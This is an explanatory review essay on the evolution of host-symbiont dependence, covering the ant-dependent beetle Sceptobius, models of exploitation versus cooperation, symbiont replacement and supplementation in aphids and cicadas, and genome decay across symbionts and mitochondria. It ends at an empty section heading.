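A beetle that lives with ants shows how selection can prevent a return to independent life without the loss of many genes. *Symbiotic entrenchment through ecological Catch-22* (Naragon, Viliunas and colleagues, 2026) examines *Sceptobius lativentris*, a rove beetle found only with velvety tree ants in southern California. The beetle cannot live without the ants, though it is not an endosymbiont. Waxy compounds called hydrocarbons on an insect's surface keep it from drying out, and ants also use them to recognise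 nestmates. *Sceptobius* has switched off its own hydrocarbon production and gets the compounds by climbing onto ants and grooming them. Its chemical profile then matches theirs so closely that the ants accept it and even feed it.

If the beetle started making its own hydrocarbons again, the ants would detect it. If it lost its attraction to ants, it would dry out. Reversing either trait alone would harm the beetle, so the lineage is stuck with both. *Platyusa sonomae*, a related beetle that lives with the same ants, still makes its own hydrocarbons and can complete its life cycle in the laboratory without them.

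Naragon and colleagues point out that gene loss may only reinforce a symbiont's existing dependence on its host, although biologists often assume that it creates the dependence. Their study of a beetle supports this possibility, but they inferred the consequences of reversing each trait and did not watch a beetle lineage try to return to living alone.

### Need, benefit and improvement

*Sceptobius* needs the ants, but the ants do not need it, and it eats their eggs and larvae. Even where both partners need each other, three claims are easy to confuse:

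- The partners need each other: each does worse if it loses the other.
- The partners benefit each other: each supplies something worth more than it costs, apart from making up for problems that the partnership itself created.
- The partners are better off than before: each reproduces more successfully than its ancestors did before they joined.

A host's dependence on a symbiont shows that the host would do worse without it now, but not that the host gained by acquiring it. Imagine an insect that has 100 young, then acquires a bacterium that supplies nothing and reduces the number to 95. After many generations, the insect's development comes to rely on the bacterium, and insects without it have only 10 young. Removing the bacterium in an experiment would then reduce reproduction by 89%, even though the insect had more young before acquiring it.

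Bennett and Moran accept that hosts can become dependent on harmful microbes in this way, and give *Wolbachia* as an example. Gerardo and Hurst (2017), in *Q&A*, make the same point about removal experiments in general, and add that the antibiotics researchers often use to remove bacteria can harm the host directly. Tetracycline, for example, impairs mitochondria, so treated animals may do worse for reasons unrelated to the missing symbiont.

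Aphids benefit from the amino acids that *Buchnera* makes. It is harder to say whether an aphid is better off than its ancestors, because those ancestors probably ate something else. Whether the bacterium benefits is even less clear. Biologists usually presume that symbionts gain from being passed reliably to the host's offspring and from having fewer competitors. But Gerardo and Hurst note that researchers rarely know how well either partner reproduced when the association began, and a symbiont's free-living ancestor may have reproduced faster.

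### Which hosts depend most on their bacteria

Fisher and colleagues looked for patterns in dependence across many kinds of hosts, including insects, plants, fungi, molluscs and worms. They collected 378 measurements from 84 published studies in which researchers had compared hosts with and without their bacteria. The data covered 106 partnerships between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 host species. They included only bacteria with a reported benefit, and calculated dependence as

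100 × (fitness with symbiont − fitness without symbiont) / fitness with symbiont

A host that has 50 young with its bacteria and 10 without them scores 80%. Some studies didn't count young, so their scores use body size, survival, development time or resistance to disease instead.

| Symbionts removed | Average loss of host fitness |
|---|---|
| Vertically transmitted | 52% |
| Horizontally transmitted | 21% |
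| Nutritional | 43% |
| Defensive | 28% |
| Nutritional and vertically transmitted | 61% |
| Nutritional and horizontally transmitted | 19% |

The difference between vertical and horizontal transmission remained after the researchers accounted for related species' tendency to resemble each other. The printed intervals for this result extend slightly past zero, which conflicts with the strong statistical significance reported beside them and may be a misprint. As a check, the researchers moved two symbionts with some transmission through fathers into the horizontal group, and the estimated difference was about 27 percentage points, with an interval from 7 to 53.

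The difference between nutritional and defensive symbionts is less certain. A defensive symbiont helps only when enemies are present, so an experiment with too few enemies will underestimate its value. The plotted comparison also includes only seven partnerships with defensive symbionts.

Vertically transmitted symbionts clearly had smaller genomes than horizontally transmitted ones. Fisher and colleagues also reported that, among vertically transmitted symbionts, hosts depended more on those with smaller genomes. The second finding would fit the rabbit hole theory well, but it is only weak evidence because it rests on 12 partnerships and the intervals around the estimates include zero by a wide margin.

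Among the 54 partnerships with an estimated age, older ones did not show significantly more dependence, which does not support the idea that dependence and genome reduction both simply increase with time. Hosts were also not significantly more dependent on bacteria inside their cells than on those outside them. *Stammera* is consistent with this, since it lives outside its host's cells but has a very small genome and is essential to the beetle.

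These are correlations, and at least three causes could produce them. Vertical transmission could lead to dependence by keeping the same lineages together long enough to adapt to each other. Hosts that already depended on a bacterium could have evolved reliable ways of passing it on. Or a poor diet could favour both dependence and vertical transmission. Vertical transmission is neither necessary nor sufficient for dependence. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* acquires its bacteria from the sea in every generation and cannot live without them. Aphids inherit the bacterium *Regiella insecticola* very reliably, but removing it caused them no appreciable harm in experiments.

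A mathematical model somewhat supports the idea that dependence can come first. In *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025) modelled free-living hosts, free-living symbionts and joined pairs. Each partner has a trait between 0 and 1 that shifts its growth from living alone to living in a pair. At 0 it grows at its full rate alone, and at 1 it can grow only in a pair. A second trait sets how strongly it stays and reproduces with its partner.

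Early in the model, mutual dependence evolved faster than joint reproduction. Joint reproduction is stricter than vertical transmission because the partners also have to coordinate when they divide. Complete dependence did not always evolve, partly because the environment could support only a limited number of pairs. The model assumes that whatever a partner invests in the pair reduces its growth when living alone, so it applies best where trade-offs like the one in *V. fischeri* exist.

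### A model of exploitation and cooperation

Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, a preprint, ask which partner gains once neither can live alone. Their model gives each partner one trait, which is the sum of small effects at many sites in its DNA. The symbiont's trait, *s*, is positive if it supplies resources to the host and negative if it takes them. The host's trait, *h*, is positive if it extracts resources from the symbiont and negative if it supplies them. The fitness of each partner is

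*W*(host) = e^(*αs* + *δh*)

*W*(symbiont) = e^(−*βs* − *εh*)

The four Greek letters are positive numbers that give the effect of a one-unit change in a trait. When *s* and *h* are both zero, both fitnesses equal 1, which is the baseline for judging whether either partner has gained. If *α* and *β* are both 0.001 and the symbiont evolves from *s* = 0 to *s* = 20, the host's fitness rises by about 2% and the symbiont's falls by about 2%.

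Selection acts on the symbiont's trait at two levels. Each host contains *K* symbionts, and a mutant that takes one unit more from the host has an advantage of about *β* over its neighbours. Chance interferes less with this advantage when *K* is larger. The host's trait doesn't affect this competition, because all the symbionts in one host experience it equally, so *ε* does not appear in the result.

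Meanwhile, hosts with more generous symbionts leave more offspring, with an advantage of about *α* per unit of generosity. This selection is less effective when the number of hosts, *N*, is small, so hosts with exploitative symbionts then survive more often.

Symbionts may also move between hosts. In each generation, a host receives one symbiont from the general pool with probability *m*. Transfer favours exploitation because a symbiont that harms its host can escape the consequences by spreading to others. Combining these effects, Lynch and colleagues find that symbionts evolve to supply their hosts only if

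*Nα* > *β*(*K* + 2*Nm*)

The left side is the strength of selection among hosts relative to chance. The right side is the strength of selection for exploitation, which increases with the number of symbionts per host and with transfer. *m* is zero under strict vertical transmission, so the condition becomes *N* > *βK*/*α*. The table shows the host population needed if *K* is 1,000 and *α* and *β* are both 0.001.

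| Chance that a host receives a symbiont in each generation | Host population above which cooperation evolves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,250 |
| 40% | 5,000 |
| 50% or more | No population is large enough |

Strict vertical transmission therefore aligns the partners' interests only when the host population is large enough. If selection is weak, the change is gradual near the threshold. With the same numbers, no transfer, and mutation that favours neither direction, the symbiont would carry the cooperative version at about 27% of its DNA sites in a population of 500 hosts, 50% in one of 1,000, and 88% in one of 2,000.

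The threshold rises if symbionts mutate often. Without recombination, useful mutations in different genomes compete, and only one genome can take over. In simulations, this interference weakened selection for cooperation, especially when each host had many symbionts. If symbionts change the host cell so that it can hold more of them, that can also favour exploitation, because a larger *K* makes selection among them more effective.

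Stalemates arise because the host evolves too. In this model, a host always gains by extracting more from its symbionts, so *h* tends to rise while exploitative symbionts push *s* down. Suppose each trait can range from −50 to 50, and *α* and *δ* are both 0.001. Symbionts with *s* = −50 reduce the host's fitness by about 5%. A host with *h* = 50 exactly recovers that loss, so it is no better off than at the start, although both partners have changed greatly.

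Much of this follows from how the model defines the traits. Any change in *s* that helps a symbiont against its neighbours harms the host, and Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they built this conflict into the model. Many real mutations, such as those that damage the ribosome, harm both partners. O'Fallon's earlier model included such mutations as well, and in that model movement between hosts helped selection remove them. Movement can therefore help preserve a symbiont's genes while making it more exploitative.

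The main version of the model also keeps the number of symbionts constant, so a host loses nothing by weakening the bacteria it needs. The baseline leaves out any benefit the partners gained by joining. Lynch and colleagues say that symbiosis may have allowed insects to adopt a new way of life. Their result concerns what happens afterwards, so it does not conflict with the evidence that symbionts enabled insects to feed on sap.

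*Buchnera* should meet the model's condition for cooperation fairly easily, because it rarely moves between aphid families and its effective population size within a line of aphids is only about 10 to 20. If that is the right value for *K*, the threshold is about 15 aphids when *α* and *β* are equal, and 15,000 when *β* is a thousand times larger. Many aphid species probably have effective populations above that.

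Individual mutations could still be exceptions. Perreau and colleagues found a mutant with a large advantage inside aphids and no detectable effect on the aphids themselves. If its advantage were 0.5 and it reduced aphid reproduction by only 0.01%, the threshold would be about 75,000 aphids, though this is a rough estimate because the formula assumes small advantages. A reduction that small could determine whether the mutant spreads, but no ordinary laboratory experiment would detect it.

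### How to test who gains

Gerardo and Hurst summarise the usual account, in which vertical transmission ties a symbiont's reproduction to its host's, so selection favours symbionts that help the host and hosts that look after their symbionts. They add that the partners may still exploit each other to some extent. Lynch and colleagues agree that vertical transmission helps cooperation, but think cooperation requires narrower conditions and that many apparent mutualisms may be stalemates or exploitation by the symbiont.

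Brockhurst and colleagues also doubt that partnerships usually begin with mutual benefit, because unrelated species are unlikely to have closely matching interests when they first meet. They think it more plausible that hosts first capture and exploit useful microbes, and that vertical transmission and dependence later align the partners' interests. An obligate partnership could therefore have begun with either mutual benefit or exploitation.

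More removal experiments on old partnerships will not settle this, because they measure only how much the partners now need each other. The ancestors of aphids and *Buchnera* no longer exist, so nobody can measure how well each reproduced before they joined. Researchers could instead create new partnerships in the laboratory, freeze samples of both partners at the start, let the pair evolve together, and then compare the evolved partners with their ancestors, alone and together. If the usual account is right, both should reproduce better together than their ancestors did alone. In a stalemate, dependence would increase while the host's reproduction stayed about the same.

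Such experiments may be short enough to be practical, since Gerardo and Hurst report that dependence evolved rapidly in laboratory studies of amoebae and bacteria. But they would cover only a tiny fraction of the time aphids and *Buchnera* have spent together, so they could miss the effects of slow decay.

In natural partnerships, researchers could estimate the quantities in Lynch and colleagues' model: the effective numbers of hosts and symbionts, the rate of transfer, and the effects of symbiont mutations on both partners. The model predicts that symbionts supply the most, relative to what they consume, where host populations are large, few symbionts pass to each offspring, and transfer is rare. A comparison across many species could test this if it measured what each partner gives and takes, which Fisher and colleagues' study of 106 partnerships does not show.

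## Replacement partners and symbioses that avoid decay

An insect that depends on a decaying symbiont can survive if another microbe takes over the functions the symbiont has lost. The new microbe may join the old one, which biologists call supplementation, or take its place, which they call replacement. Both have happened many times in insects. But some inherited bacteria have hardly decayed, and comparing them with *Buchnera* helps show what causes decay.

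### A second partner in the cedar aphid

The *Buchnera* bacterium in the cedar aphid, *Cinara cedri*, has one of the smallest known *Buchnera* genomes. It can no longer make riboflavin (vitamin B2) and cannot make the amino acid tryptophan on its own. In *Serratia symbiotica from the Aphid Cinara cedri*, Lamelas, Gosalbes and colleagues (2011) sequenced the genome of the aphid's other essential bacterium, a strain of *Serratia symbiotica*, and found the missing genes there.

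In the cedar aphid, *Buchnera* and *Serratia* make tryptophan together. Two genes, *trpE* and *trpG*, are needed to make a compound called anthranilate, and four others, *trpA* to *trpD*, to turn it into tryptophan. The pea aphid's *Buchnera* has all six. The cedar aphid's *Buchnera* has only the first two and its *Serratia* only the other four, so *Buchnera* has to supply the anthranilate for *Serratia* to turn into tryptophan. They split the production of lysine, another amino acid, in a similar way, with *Buchnera* carrying out the first step and *Serratia* the other eight.

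The pea aphid's *Serratia* suggests how this began. The aphid can live without that strain, which has also lost *trpE* and *trpG* and kept the other four genes. *Serratia* probably lost the two genes while *Buchnera* was already supplying anthranilate. At that stage *Serratia* needed *Buchnera*, but the aphid could still do without *Serratia*. Once the cedar aphid's *Buchnera* lost the other four genes, the aphid needed both bacteria. Lamelas and colleagues suggest that this exchange alone could have made the arrangement permanent.

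The table shows how far each bacterium has decayed. It counts only the main chromosome.

| Bacterium | Way of life | Base pairs | Protein-coding genes | Recognisable pseudogenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Serratia proteamaculans* | Free-living | 5,448,853 | 4,891 | 12 |
| *Serratia symbiotica* of the pea aphid | Optional partner | 2,789,218 | 2,098 | 550 |
| *Serratia symbiotica* of the cedar aphid | Essential partner | 1,762,765 | 672 | 58 |
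| *Buchnera* of the cedar aphid | Essential partner | 416,380 | 357 | 3 |

Most of the dead genes in the cedar aphid's *Serratia* have mutated beyond recognition, so few pseudogenes can be identified. Only 38.7% of its DNA still codes for anything, the lowest share then known in an insect symbiont. If the stretches between its genes were as short as those in its partner *Buchnera*, its chromosome would have about 771,000 base pairs, less than half its present length.

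Lamelas and colleagues inferred the exchange of nutrients from each bacterium's genes rather than measuring it. Similar arrangements are fairly common, though. *Ecological Mercenaries* reports that aphids have acquired a second essential partner at least six times, from ten species of formerly optional bacteria, and that more than 10% of aphid species may have one. *Buchnera*'s genome tends to be smaller in these aphids. According to *Complex host/symbiont integration of a multi-partner symbiotic system in the eusocial aphid*, it is about 0.4 million base pairs in several lineages with a second partner, compared with a typical 0.6 million. As with the planthoppers, it is hard to tell whether the second partner arrived before or after these losses.

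Supplementation can keep a damaged symbiont going for a very long time. In the Lachninae, the subfamily that includes the cedar aphid, *Buchnera* had lost the ability to make riboflavin by the time of the group's common ancestor, about 95 million years ago. The matching family trees in *Insect-bacteria parallel evolution in multiple-co-obligate-aphid association* suggest that mothers have continued to pass *Buchnera* on. But the second partner does not repair *Buchnera*, and the aphid now needs both bacteria to survive.

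### Replacing the old partner

Aphids have rarely replaced *Buchnera* altogether. *Unity Makes Strength*, a 2019 review, lists only two documented cases. Some Asian aphids of the tribe Cerataphidini have an inherited yeast-like fungus instead, which can make more kinds of nutrients than *Buchnera*. In the genus *Geopemphigus*, another bacterium has replaced it. Second partners, which live alongside *Buchnera*, seem easier to replace. In several *Cinara* species, bacteria of three other genera have replaced *Serratia*.

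Other insects have replaced partners that were just as old. The ancestors of spittlebugs had two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Zinderia*. In some spittlebugs, a relative of *Sodalis*, the genus found in tsetse flies, has replaced *Zinderia*, while *Sulcia* has remained. According to *Pesticide residue exposure provides different responses of the microbiomes of distinct cultures*, a study of mites that discusses this case, the new bacterium's genome allows it to make fatty acids, parts of the bacterial cell wall, and six or more vitamins and related compounds. That is far more than one would expect of an old symbiont with a heavily reduced genome.

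Relatives of *Sodalis* probably also replaced the ancient symbiont *Nardonella* in grain weevils, according to *Symbiotic cornucopia of the monophagous planthopper Ommatidiotus dissimilis*. *Nardonella* has lived in weevils for more than 125 million years and is still useful to some of them. In *Biological Role of Nardonella Endosymbiont in Its Weevil Host*, Kuriwada, Hosokawa and colleagues (2010) removed it from sweet potato weevils by feeding the larvae an antibiotic. The treated insects were lighter and grew more slowly, although the antibiotic itself may have contributed.

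*Unity Makes Strength* reports that the bacterium *Hodgkinia* replaced an earlier partner, *Zinderia*, in the ancestors of cicadas. In some Japanese cicadas, a fungus related to insect parasites has since replaced *Hodgkinia*.

A new symbiont can eliminate an old one without being any better for the host. In *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont* (2026), researchers introduced *Sodalis* into *Oryzaephilus* beetles, and it eliminated their ancient symbiont, *Shikimatogenerans*. The beetles gained no net benefit, and *Sodalis* remained harmful to them. Biologists usually assume that a replacement succeeds because the old symbiont has decayed and the new one serves the host better. The paper sets four conditions for a true replacement, and the experiment met all of them except a net benefit to the host.

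These beetles can survive without their old symbiont, at least when the air is not too dry and they have few enemies. Aphids, however, need the nutrients that *Buchnera* supplies. A microbe that eliminated *Buchnera* before it could supply those nutrients itself would probably leave the aphids with few or no young, and its own lineage would die out with theirs. This may be one reason aphids add a partner more often than they replace *Buchnera*.

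### Why newcomers decay too

*Sodalis* also shows that a newcomer's genes decay after it settles in a host. *Sodalis praecaptivus* can live without a permanent host, and researchers isolated it from a patient with a puncture wound from a crab apple tree. *Winding paths to simplicity* reports that its genome has 4.7 million base pairs, 3,993 intact protein-coding genes and only 61 pseudogenes. The tsetse fly symbiont *Sodalis glossinidius* has about 16 times as many pseudogenes.

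The genome of the southern green shield bug's *Sodalis* is about as large as that of *S. praecaptivus*, but *From eggs to guts* reports that it contains thousands of pseudogenes. Another member of the genus has become essential to its host and has a highly reduced genome.

A new symbiont brings the host working genes, but if only mothers pass it on, it faces the same bottlenecks and isolation that damaged the old one. The cedar aphid's *Serratia*, with 672 protein-coding genes, is already far into this decay. Replacement therefore delays the host's need for another partner, perhaps by many millions of years.

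### Hodgkinia: one symbiont becomes several

In some cicadas, *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages instead of being replaced, and none of these lineages has a full set of genes. Where it has not split, its single genome can be as small as 144,000 base pairs.

Suppose one *Hodgkinia* cell loses gene A and another loses gene B. If the products of these genes can move between cells, a cicada with descendants of both mutants still has everything it needs. By chance, the mutants may replace the original bacteria that had both genes. From then on the cicada needs both lineages, and selection among cicadas preserves both. Without recombination, the two working genes cannot come together again in one cell. Each lineage can lose any gene that the other still has, and each can split again.

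Van Leuven and colleagues described a case with two such lineages in 2014. Łukasik and colleagues reported in 2018 that *Hodgkinia* had split at least six separate times in the South American cicada genus *Tettigades* over about four million years. Cicadas with a split symbiont had two to six lineages, which together had nearly all the genes of their undivided ancestor.

The process has gone much further in a periodical cicada that spends 13 years underground. Campbell and colleagues found that its *Hodgkinia* genomes add up to about 1.1 million base pairs, almost ten times the likely size of the ancestral genome. The total is large because many genes now exist in several lineages and the lineages also carry the remains of broken genes. The extra DNA probably gives the cicada nothing that the single ancestor did not.

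Having several *Hodgkinia* lineages makes reproduction harder for a cicada, because every egg needs all of them, including the rare ones. If a lineage makes up 1% of the *Hodgkinia* in a mother and each egg receives 100 cells at random, about 37% of the eggs will lack it. The mother would have to pass on about 460 cells per egg to reduce that share to 1%. If six lineages were equally common, 40 cells would be enough. In real cicadas, some lineages are over a hundred times as abundant as others. Campbell and colleagues later found that the eggs they examined seemed to receive the full set, and that cicadas with more complex *Hodgkinia* did this by passing on up to six times as many cells.

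### Bivalves that keep symbionts inside their cells

Insects make it hard to tell why symbiont genomes decay, because their oldest symbionts mostly live inside cells, pass only from mother to young and rarely or never recombine. Some marine bivalves separate these factors. Their symbionts, bacteria that use energy from sulphide or methane to make food for their hosts, all live inside gill cells but reach new hosts in different ways.

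In *Horizontal transmission and recombination maintain forever young bacterial symbiont genomes*, Russell, Pepper-Tunick and colleagues (2020) compared six of these partnerships in three groups of bivalves. They tested whether the bacteria ever move between unrelated hosts by comparing the symbionts' family trees with those of the hosts' mitochondria, which also pass from mother to offspring. The trees did not match in any of the six, so all the symbionts must have moved between hosts at least occasionally.

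Even very rare movement can keep two trees from matching, so this test does not show how often movement happens. The researchers therefore also measured how much the bacteria in a single host differed from each other.

| Host group | Transmission | Genetic variety within one host | Genome | Ratio of protein-changing to silent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bathymodiolus* mussels | Horizontal | High | Similar to that of free-living relatives | 0.083 |
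| Solemyid bivalves | Mixed | Intermediate | Similar to that of free-living relatives | 0.096 |
| Vesicomyid clams | Almost entirely from the mother | Almost none | 1.0 to 1.2 million base pairs, about half the size of the others | 0.14 |

The variety matters because recombination between identical genomes changes nothing. In the mussels and solemyids, two bacteria from the same animal are almost as different as two from different animals, so recombination has many opportunities to change a genome. Computer simulations fitted to the data suggest that, in one mussel symbiont, recombination has introduced about 46 times as many DNA changes as mutation. That ratio is higher than 96% of those measured in other bacteria and archaea.

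The clam symbionts recombine less, but they still do it despite lacking many of the genes that recombination normally requires. They have lived in clams for roughly 70 to 80 million years, while some insect symbionts have lost most of their genomes in 5 to 20 million. Russell and colleagues conclude that occasional movement between hosts has held the clam symbionts at an intermediate stage. They think the rate of movement in clams may be close to the lowest that still protects a genome.

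The most useful comparison is between solemyids and vesicomyids, because both put tens to hundreds of bacteria into each egg. A narrower bottleneck is therefore unlikely to explain why only the vesicomyid symbionts have smaller genomes and a clearly higher ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations. More frequent mixing of symbionts in solemyids is a better explanation.

The difference in genome size is weaker evidence than it looks. Free-living bacteria from the same branch as the clam symbionts have genomes of only 1.17 to 1.71 million base pairs. If the symbionts' ancestor had a genome at the top of that range, a symbiont with 1.0 million base pairs has lost about 42% of its DNA. (The paper gives 58% as the maximum loss, but that seems to be the share that remains.) If the ancestor's genome was at the bottom, the larger symbiont genomes have not shrunk at all.

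The solemyid symbionts also contain far more mobile elements than the others. *Cappable-Seq reveals the transcriptional landscape of stress responses* points out that the spread of these elements can slow or reverse the shrinking of a genome. A large genome may therefore contain a lot of DNA that is useless to the bacterium. The ratio of protein-changing to silent changes avoids this problem because it uses only genes that the symbionts share. It supports the same conclusion, although the comparison still includes only three independently evolved groups.

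### A small genome in good repair

*Glomeribacter gigasporarum* shows that a genome can shrink without accumulating much damage. This bacterium lives in some of the fungi that help plant roots take up minerals, and its partnership with them is about 400 million years old. It passes to new fungi in their spores, but it also occasionally moves between unrelated fungi and undergoes some recombination. Its genome has 1.7 million base pairs, compared with 8 to 9 million in free-living relatives, so it may have lost about four fifths of its DNA.

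Mondo, Salvioli and colleagues (2016), in *Nondegenerative evolution in ancient heritable bacterial endosymbionts of fungi*, found few signs of decay in what remains of the *Glomeribacter* genome. *Glomeribacter* has nearly all the usual DNA repair genes, and its ribosomal RNA, unlike *Buchnera*'s, is not unstable. Its estimated mutation rate per year is about a hundredth of *Buchnera*'s and half of *E. coli*'s. The ratio of protein-changing to silent changes across its genes followed a pattern like that of free-living bacteria, not *Buchnera*, which suggests that selection is still removing mildly harmful mutations.

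The study's estimate of effective population size, about 144 million for *Glomeribacter*, is less convincing. Earlier estimates were 10 million for *Buchnera* and 25 million for *E. coli*. These figures refer to whole populations spread over many hosts, unlike the 10 to 20 within one line of aphids. *Buchnera*'s genome has plainly decayed, yet its figure is only 2.5 times smaller than *E. coli*'s, so the measure does not predict decay well. The method also assumes that the bacteria mix freely. The three *Glomeribacter* genomes came from two genera of fungi, and if the bacterial lineages are mostly isolated, the differences between their genomes may show only how long ago the lineages separated.

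*Glomeribacter* also complicates Moran's first test, in which faster change in the ribosomal RNA gene counted as a sign of harmful mutations. This gene has evolved faster in *Glomeribacter* than in free-living relatives, although the RNA shows no damage. In simulations by Mondo and colleagues, rare recombination in a mostly clonal population was enough to make lineages look as if they had evolved faster. The simulations left out selection, so they show only that this explanation is possible.

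Two things besides recombination could have protected *Glomeribacter*. Each fungal spore contains about 3,500 to 26,000 of the bacteria, while an aphid passes on about 800 *Buchnera*, so *Glomeribacter* has a wider bottleneck. The fungus can also live without *Glomeribacter*, so if a line of the bacteria decays until it is useless, the fungus may lose it and later acquire a healthier one. An aphid has to keep its *Buchnera* or die out.

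### Inherited bacteria that live outside cells

Genome decay also occurs in symbionts that live outside their host's cells, so living inside a cell cannot be its only cause. *Ishikawaella capsulata* lives in the midgut of plataspid stinkbugs, and mothers leave it beside their eggs in small capsules. *Dynamics of Insect–Microbiome Interaction Influence Host and Microbial Symbiont* (Gupta and Nair, 2020) lists it as inherited, essential and extracellular. Its genome has only about 0.75 million base pairs, not much more than *Buchnera*'s. *Stammera*, the tortoise beetle symbiont, is a similar case.

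Bean bugs carry bacteria in the gut too, but their young pick up *Burkholderia* from the environment in each generation. These bacteria have kept large genomes, as one would expect if genome decay depends more on whether hosts inherit their bacteria than on where in the body the bacteria live.

*Verminephrobacter*, a symbiont of earthworms, has avoided decay despite being inherited for tens of millions of years. Its genome has not shrunk noticeably. It lives in the worms' excretory organs, again outside cells. Earthworms are hermaphrodites, and both partners in a mating can contribute bacteria to the cocoon in which the young develop, so *Verminephrobacter* from different families meet regularly. The bacteria can also take up DNA from their surroundings.

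*Ishikawaella* and *Verminephrobacter* are both old, inherited and extracellular, so the opportunity to mix is a plausible reason for their different fates. But another difference is that stinkbugs need *Ishikawaella* to reach adulthood, while earthworms can live without *Verminephrobacter*.

### Is isolation the cause?

The table brings together the main cases.

| Symbiont | Location | Transmission | Recombination | Genome |
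|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Buchnera* in aphids | Inside cells | Mother | Rare or absent | Very small, with much damage |
| Symbionts of vesicomyid clams | Inside cells | Mother, with rare movement between hosts | Modest | Small to intermediate, moderate decay |
| Symbionts of solemyid bivalves | Inside cells | Mother and other hosts | Frequent | Large |
| Symbionts of *Bathymodiolus* mussels | Inside cells | Horizontal | Very frequent | Large |
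| *Glomeribacter* in fungi | Inside cells | Spores, with rare movement between hosts | Limited | Much reduced, little damage |
| *Ishikawaella* in stinkbugs | Gut | Mother | Probably rare | Very small |
| *Verminephrobacter* in earthworms | Excretory organs | Both parents | Takes up outside DNA | Not noticeably reduced |

Living inside host cells is neither necessary nor sufficient for severe genome decay. *Ishikawaella* has decayed while living outside host cells, and the mussel and solemyid symbionts have kept large genomes while living inside them. The worst decay is in bacteria that pass only from mother to offspring and seldom or never meet other lineages. These cases are informative partly because they are unusual, so they are not a random sample and can't be used to calculate how strong the effect is.

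Location may still matter indirectly, because entering the host's cells may be the usual way that insect symbionts become isolated. *The Di-Symbiotic Systems in the Aphids Sipha maydis and Periphyllus lyropictus* attributes their isolation to life inside cells, where they have no access to DNA from other bacteria. The bivalves show that this isolation can be undone if bacteria from different hosts regularly enter the same animal.

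Age may also explain some decay, but it does not make decay inevitable. *Recombination in Bacterial Genomes* notes that symbionts in longer and more stable partnerships tend to recombine less, so old symbionts might have decayed because they have had more time. However, *Glomeribacter* has been in fungi longer than *Buchnera* has been in aphids, and two of the solemyid symbionts have kept large genomes since their hosts separated about 129 million years ago.

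The host's need for the symbiont does not explain the pattern either. *Glomeribacter* and *Verminephrobacter* are optional for their hosts, but the bivalves depend almost completely on their bacteria for food. Solemyids have lost most of their digestive tract, yet their symbionts have kept large genomes.

The possibility that decay causes isolation is harder to rule out. A bacterium that has lost the genes it needs to survive outside a host cannot travel to a new one, and a bacterium that has lost *recA* is less able to use the DNA it encounters. Isolation probably starts the process in many cases and decay then makes the isolation worse, but comparing living species cannot show which came first in each lineage.

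Living partly outside the host could also keep a symbiont's genome large, even without recombination. A mussel symbiont that has to survive in seawater needs genes that *Buchnera* can do without, so selection keeps them. *Glomeribacter* helps separate the two effects. It lives only in fungi and has lost most of the genes its free-living relatives have, including one for a key step in breaking down sugar, but its remaining genes are in good condition. Occasional recombination seems to have protected the genes *Glomeribacter* uses in its host, but not its ability to live alone.

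## What mitochondria lost and what the host cell took over

Mitochondria have lost a larger share of their ancestors' genes than *Buchnera* has, yet the cells that contain them have flourished for well over a billion years. Mitochondria are organelles, which are specialised compartments inside a cell. Most of them use oxygen to release energy from food and store it in ATP, the molecule that powers most of the cell's work. Many of the genes they lost are now in the nucleus, which holds the cell's main chromosomes. The cell makes proteins from these genes and sends the proteins to the mitochondria.

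### The bacterial ancestor

The DNA that remains in mitochondria most resembles that of the alphaproteobacteria, a large group with both free-living and parasitic members. The host was probably similar to the Asgard archaea, according to *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* (Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston, 2024). Archaea are single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but form a separate branch of life.

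Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues (2024), in *Mitochondrial genomes revisited*, place the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes at about 1.8 billion years ago. They infer from comparisons of living species that its mitochondria already made ATP much as today's do and had genes for at least 69 proteins. No intermediate stages survive from before that time, so biologists disagree about how the partnership began.

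Many theories of how mitochondria originated start with two microbes that lived on each other's waste products. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, object that such exchanges are very common among microbes, but no other known case has led to one partner living permanently inside the other. They think it more likely that the host swallowed the bacterium as prey and failed to digest it, or that the bacterium invaded as a parasite. They accept that no direct evidence supports any of these scenarios. It is also unclear whether the host already had a nucleus.

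Lynch and colleagues also think mitochondria may have begun as parasites, because their relatives include bacteria that cause disease from inside cells. They question the common view that mitochondria made complex cells possible by giving the host a large boost in energy. Recent evidence suggests that many features of complex cells came before mitochondria.

The size of the ancestor's genome depends partly on how the ancestor lived. *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content* assumes an unreduced genome of about 5,000 genes. If the ancestor was already a parasite inside cells, it could have lost many genes before this host took it in. *Rickettsia prowazekii*, the alphaproteobacterium that causes typhus, has about 830 protein-coding genes, while its free-living relative *Caulobacter crescentus* has about 3,700.

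*Rickettsia* doesn't settle the question, because its genome may have shrunk long after its lineage split from that of mitochondria. Bacterial genes in the nuclei of living eukaryotes might set a minimum for the ancestor's genome, but Zachar and Boza point out that some could have come from other, closely related bacteria. On either view, most of the loss happened before the last common ancestor of eukaryotes. A fall to 69 genes is a loss of nearly 99% from 5,000, or about 92% from 830.

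| Genome | Protein-coding genes |
|---|---|
| Ancestor of mitochondria, if unreduced | About 5,000 |
| *Caulobacter crescentus*, free-living | About 3,700 |
| *Rickettsia prowazekii*, parasite | About 830 |
| Mitochondria of the last common ancestor of eukaryotes | At least 69 |
| Mitochondria of the jakobid *Reclinomonas americana* | 67 |
| Human mitochondria | 13 |
| Mitochondria of malaria parasites | 3 |
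| Mitochondria of the alga *Chromera velia* | 2 |

The mitochondria of jakobids, a group of free-living single-celled eukaryotes, have the most genes of any known. Human mitochondrial DNA has 37 genes, of which 13 are for proteins, two are for the RNA of the mitochondrion's own ribosomes, and 22 are for transfer RNAs, which bring amino acids to the ribosome. Fungal and animal mitochondria have almost the same set of protein-coding genes, but Butenko and colleagues conclude that the two groups reached this set through separate losses. Some parasites that live without oxygen have no mitochondrial DNA.

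### Deletion, transfer and replacement

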